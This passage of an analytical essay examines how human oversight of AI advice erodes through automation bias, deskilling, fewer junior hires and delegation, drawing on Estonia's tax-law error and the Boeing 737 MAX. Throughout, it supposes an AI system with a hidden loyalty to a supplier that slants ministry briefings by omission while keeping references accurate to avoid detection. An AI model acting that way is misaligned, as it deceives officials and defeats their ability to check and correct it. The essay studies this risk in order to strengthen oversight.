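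A gambling operator's lawyer spotted the error first, according to Assodigitale's *Estonia scopre un vuoto fiscale sui casinò online grazie a un prototipo*, which summarises a WIRED article. Aivar Kokk, a member of parliament's finance committee, alerted the public broadcaster ERR. The committee's chair, Annely Akkermann, said that ministry lawyers, committee staff, members of parliament and the president had all read the bill, but "No one noticed it", as quoted in SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026).

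AI was used only after the error became public. Luukas Ilves, a former senior official, gave Claude and Gemini the law and the amendment and asked whether the texts contained inconsistencies. Both found the mistake immediately. He then spent three or four hours building a tool that examines every bill on parliament's website, according to *From Slip-Up to Solution*, modparl's interview with him. Stokel-Walker credits the tool with flagging the error, but it did not exist when the error became public.

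Ilves's test was not quite fair, because he knew there was a mistake to find. It is still good evidence that a check costing almost nothing could have caught a mistake that many readers missed. Officials also told him they had used the tool to correct new mistakes in bills they were working on.

The casinos went untaxed for two months, which cost the state roughly €4 million. Eight of the country's 41 online operators donated about €497,000 to make up for January, according to ERR News' *Casinos voluntarily pay €500,000 in donations after tax error*. With €4 million at stake, a €200 check that finds half of all errors would pay for itself even if only one bill in 10,000 contained such an error, so the expense of checking does not explain why Estonia missed this one. Its finance minister said that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval. The people who did read it probably saw what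 they expected to see, so a reader that makes different mistakes would have been more useful than a cheap one.

The tool's weakness is false alarms. Assodigitale reports that it rated 102 of the 112 listed bills as high risk, and Ilves admits that some of these warnings are pedantic. If 91% of documents were flagged and an official had to spend £200 following up each one, a £2 AI check would end up costing about £184 per document on average. The threshold would be about 0.37%, almost as high as with no AI. Ilves built the tool in a day and expected others to improve it, so later versions may well do better.

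### Why slant is harder to punish than error

The errors in Estonia and Australia were obvious once somebody pointed them out. The tax law contradicted its own provisions for later years, and Crawford could confirm that she had not written the books. The health ministry's briefings contain no contradictions or invented sources, so a tool like Ilves's would pass all forty-eight. The misused Carney article was more like a slanted briefing, because a reader had to know what the article argued to see the problem.

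Responsibility is also easier to assign for an error than for an omission. Estonia's parliamentary administration dismissed an official over the gambling law, although the administration's director told ERR that other circumstances had contributed (SBC News, 2026). Officials can defend each omission from a short briefing, so there is rarely anyone to hold responsible.

Punishing visible errors may make slant harder to notice. A vendor that loses customers over invented references will make sure its system cites real ones, and officials who find no bad references will tend to trust the rest of the briefing. If they estimate the share of bad documents from the errors they can see, the estimate will fall below the threshold for checking, and they will stop comparing briefings with the files. Correct references would be a good reason to stop only if carelessness caused both problems, because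 someone who plants a slant on purpose has every reason to get the references right.

The ministry could protect some checks by fixing their number in advance, for example by comparing 5% of briefings with the files every year, whatever the previous year's checks found. Planting omissions in practice briefings would also help defend the budget, because an official who caught nine out of ten could show the finance ministry that result even in a year when the checks found no real slant.

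## Loss of expertise among human staff

Fixing the number of checks in advance protects the budget for checking but doesn't maintain the skill of the people who do it. An official could compare 5% of the ministry's briefings with the files every year, sign the form each time, and no longer know what a fair briefing on hospital software would contain. The second main rebuttal to the sceptics is that many checks will end up being done by people who have lost this knowledge.

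### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the effective control over it. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who doesn't know which option is best usually does well to approve the recommendation of a subordinate who does, if their interests mostly agree. Subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and ministers often face both.

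A simplified version of the model shows how control can move without anyone changing the rules. Let E be the chance that the minister's own staff find out which option is best, and e the chance that the AI system does. The system has real authority when it knows and the staff don't, which happens with probability

(1 − E)e

Let α be the chance that the option the system recommends is also the best one for the minister. Investigating is wasted effort whenever the system would have led the minister to the right choice anyway, which happens with probability αe. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of E, the minister's best choice is

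E = (1 − αe)/k

where k measures how hard investigation is for the staff, relative to what is at stake. The table assumes that α is 80%.

| Situation | Chance that staff find out for themselves | Chance that the system has real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Weak system (e = 50%), skilled staff (k = 1) | 60% | 20% |
| Strong system (e = 95%), skilled staff (k = 1) | 24% | 72% |
| Strong system (e = 95%), staff who find investigation twice as hard (k = 2) | 12% | 84% |

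The minister behaves sensibly in every row. Most of the shift comes from the system getting better, and the loss of skill adds to it. But the minister has to guess α. If the system has a hidden loyalty to the incumbent supplier, α could be close to zero for the patient-records contract and still be 80% or more for everything else, and the minister would keep investigating as little as before.

Staff can stop being a useful check in several ways. They may still have the skill but rely on the system's answer (automation bias), or they may lose the skill because they no longer use it. They may also retire, and the ministry may have trained nobody to replace them because the system was doing the junior work. A ministry can correct automation bias fairly quickly by changing how its staff work, but training a new senior official takes years.

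### Skilled people who follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss problems that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, takes this distinction from earlier research on people. Experimenters mostly measure errors of commission. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, one precise method is to count the cases in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement.

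*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with the help of an AI system's suggestions. The researchers had deliberately made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Very experienced radiologists did slightly better than inexperienced ones when the suggestion was right (82.3% correct compared with 79.7%) and much better when it was wrong (45.5% compared with 19.8%), but they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

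Wrong advice from a machine may be no more misleading than wrong advice from a person. The same paper describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whichever label it had.

Other results give the sceptics more support. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks like their own, and three other studies of experts on such tasks found only weak bias. The radiologists are a clear exception to this pattern.

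There is little research on civil servants, analysts or auditors. In an experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's. But the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had probably made officials wary of algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. It found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

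The West Point experiment tested only errors of commission, whereas the health ministry's briefings mislead by omission. Its participants also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why so few accepted its wrong answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, and that explanations can increase it unless checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

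The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The ministry's system attaches a ready-to-sign renewal letter, so disagreeing with it always takes extra work.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of advice that is nearly always right, which is what a good AI system gives. The suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong in 30% of cases, whereas an official may see hundreds of accurate summaries before a slanted one. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has not happened in n trials as 1/(n + 2). By this rule, an official who has seen 248 accurate summaries and has no other information would put the chance of an error in the next one at 1 in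 250. In the earlier example, a £200 check only just paid for itself at that error rate.

Officials are often right to rely on an accurate system, because a check by a less accurate person can add more errors than it removes. Their estimate of the system's reliability is wrong only if its errors are concentrated in one subject, as they would be if the system had a hidden loyalty to one supplier.

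### Skills that people stop using

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI after they had got used to it.

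*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors whose centres introduced AI for colonoscopies. The doctors performed 795 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it was introduced and 648 without it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

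The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

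| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, not much smaller than the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period. That group had also gained about a year and a half of practice since the first period, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

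Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Deskilling might then wear off once people work unaided again. If so, a hospital that can switch its AI off for a few months could restore its doctors' skills. Officials in a ministry that uses its system every day are in the same position as the Polish doctors, and they would be least able to work unaided just when the system failed or somebody began to doubt it.

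Both studies also followed doctors for months or a few years and measured one visual skill. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for officials who review briefings. A clinic can count the growths its doctors find, but a ministry keeps no record of how many omissions its officials would notice without help, so officials could lose this skill without the ministry knowing.

### Fewer beginners

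Senior reviewers usually learn their trade by doing junior work, such as reading hospitals' reports and writing first drafts of briefings. AI systems are good at this work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

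The declines in employment came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. They were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of it. They note that exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They also note that the gap shrinks after allowing for the education each occupation requires, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark, although their data end in 2024.

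Higher interest rates are another possible cause, since they discourage hiring in general. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates affect overall employment but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. AI has probably contributed, but how much is unknown, and the data do not measure ministries or audit offices separately.

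The loss of expertise would take years to appear. Suppose a ministry has forty senior reviewers, a tenth of them leave each year, and a recruit needs eight years to become one. If the ministry stops hiring beginners, it will still have forty seniors eight years later, because people it hired earlier keep qualifying, but the number will then start to fall. If the ministry notices two years into the decline, when thirty-two are left, and resumes hiring beginners at once, it will be down to about fourteen seniors when the first of them qualify eight years later.

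A 19% cut in junior hiring, the same size as the gap in the payroll data, would do far less harm. The number of seniors at the ministry would eventually level off at about thirty-two. The ministry would also have time to hire experienced people from elsewhere, unless other employers had cut their junior hiring too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can lose real authority without any AI. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new American airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Regulators around the world do the same, because manufacturers know their aircraft best and regulators have few staff.

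In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

The FAA did not properly understand MCAS, software that could push the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first designed it for a rare high-speed manoeuvre, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team of outside experts and FAA staff, found that the certification documents had not been updated to reflect these changes. The draft pilot manual no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that assesses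 pilots' training needs was not fully aware of it either.

MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that together killed 346 people. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA had kept the formal authority to refuse a certificate, but Boeing had most of the information and therefore most of the real authority.

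Lost expertise was only part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing probably had too few specialists on the project and that some of its engineers had limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects. The House committee found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information, because no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of these employees reported "undue pressure". The committee also found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in ways that suited Boeing. Engineers with more expertise might have asked better questions about MCAS, but they would still have needed answers from Boeing and support from their managers.

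The FAA continued its checks throughout this period. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's findings about delegated work were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the aircraft, three unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to find unsafe features. They said a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%.

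Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, explains that a law Congress passed in December 2020 made it illegal to put undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA. It also repealed two provisions of a 2018 law that had directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, the FAA must now approve the employees who act for it and appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them.

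These reforms deal mainly with independence and communication, although they also provide for continuing training of FAA staff. The inspector general's website still lists two of its fourteen recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changes to old designs, under which the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

### Keeping expertise, or borrowing it

AI might teach people as well as replace them, and the Norwegian trial gives this limited support. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had AI, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the AI. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI arrived, and the best doctors improved faster. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway. For office work, *Trusting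 the Tool* cites recent research in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. A young official who reads excellent AI summaries may have the same experience.

Some professions require people to practise without automation. US airlines, for example, must have their pilots hand-fly certain manoeuvres in a simulator. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised them. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reviewing a briefing is much more like these mental tasks than like hand-flying, which suggests that officials need unaided practice more than pilots need hand-flying practice, although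 the study did not test whether such practice works.

An institution may also be able to borrow expertise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review brought together a former accident investigator and 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. They reviewed the flight control system's certification in about five months, with only four weeks of meetings in person. Enough expertise existed to find the weaknesses in how the FAA had certified MCAS, but nobody assembled it until 346 people had died. The health ministry could similarly consult the hospitals that use each supplier's software, and a retired official could tell it which questions to ask. It would still need someone on its own staff who could recognise when a briefing was odd enough to justify consulting them.

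After the crashes, the FAA also tried a way of sharing work with Boeing that a ministry could copy. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing each new 737 MAX with its airworthiness certificate, the final approval before an aircraft can fly passengers. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. FAA (2026) reports comparable production quality whoever issued them, and the agency returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026. The arrangement covered the inspection of finished aircraft, which is more routine than judging a new design, but while it lasted, the FAA's inspectors kept doing the work themselves and could compare Boeing's work with their own.

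The health ministry could have its officials write every sixth briefing, or eight in four years, from the files before they see the system's version. Junior officials could write the drafts and learn from their senior colleagues' corrections. Any document that the officials used and the system left out would be a reason to look more closely. No ministry is known to have tested this, but a trial would take a few weeks of staff time a year.
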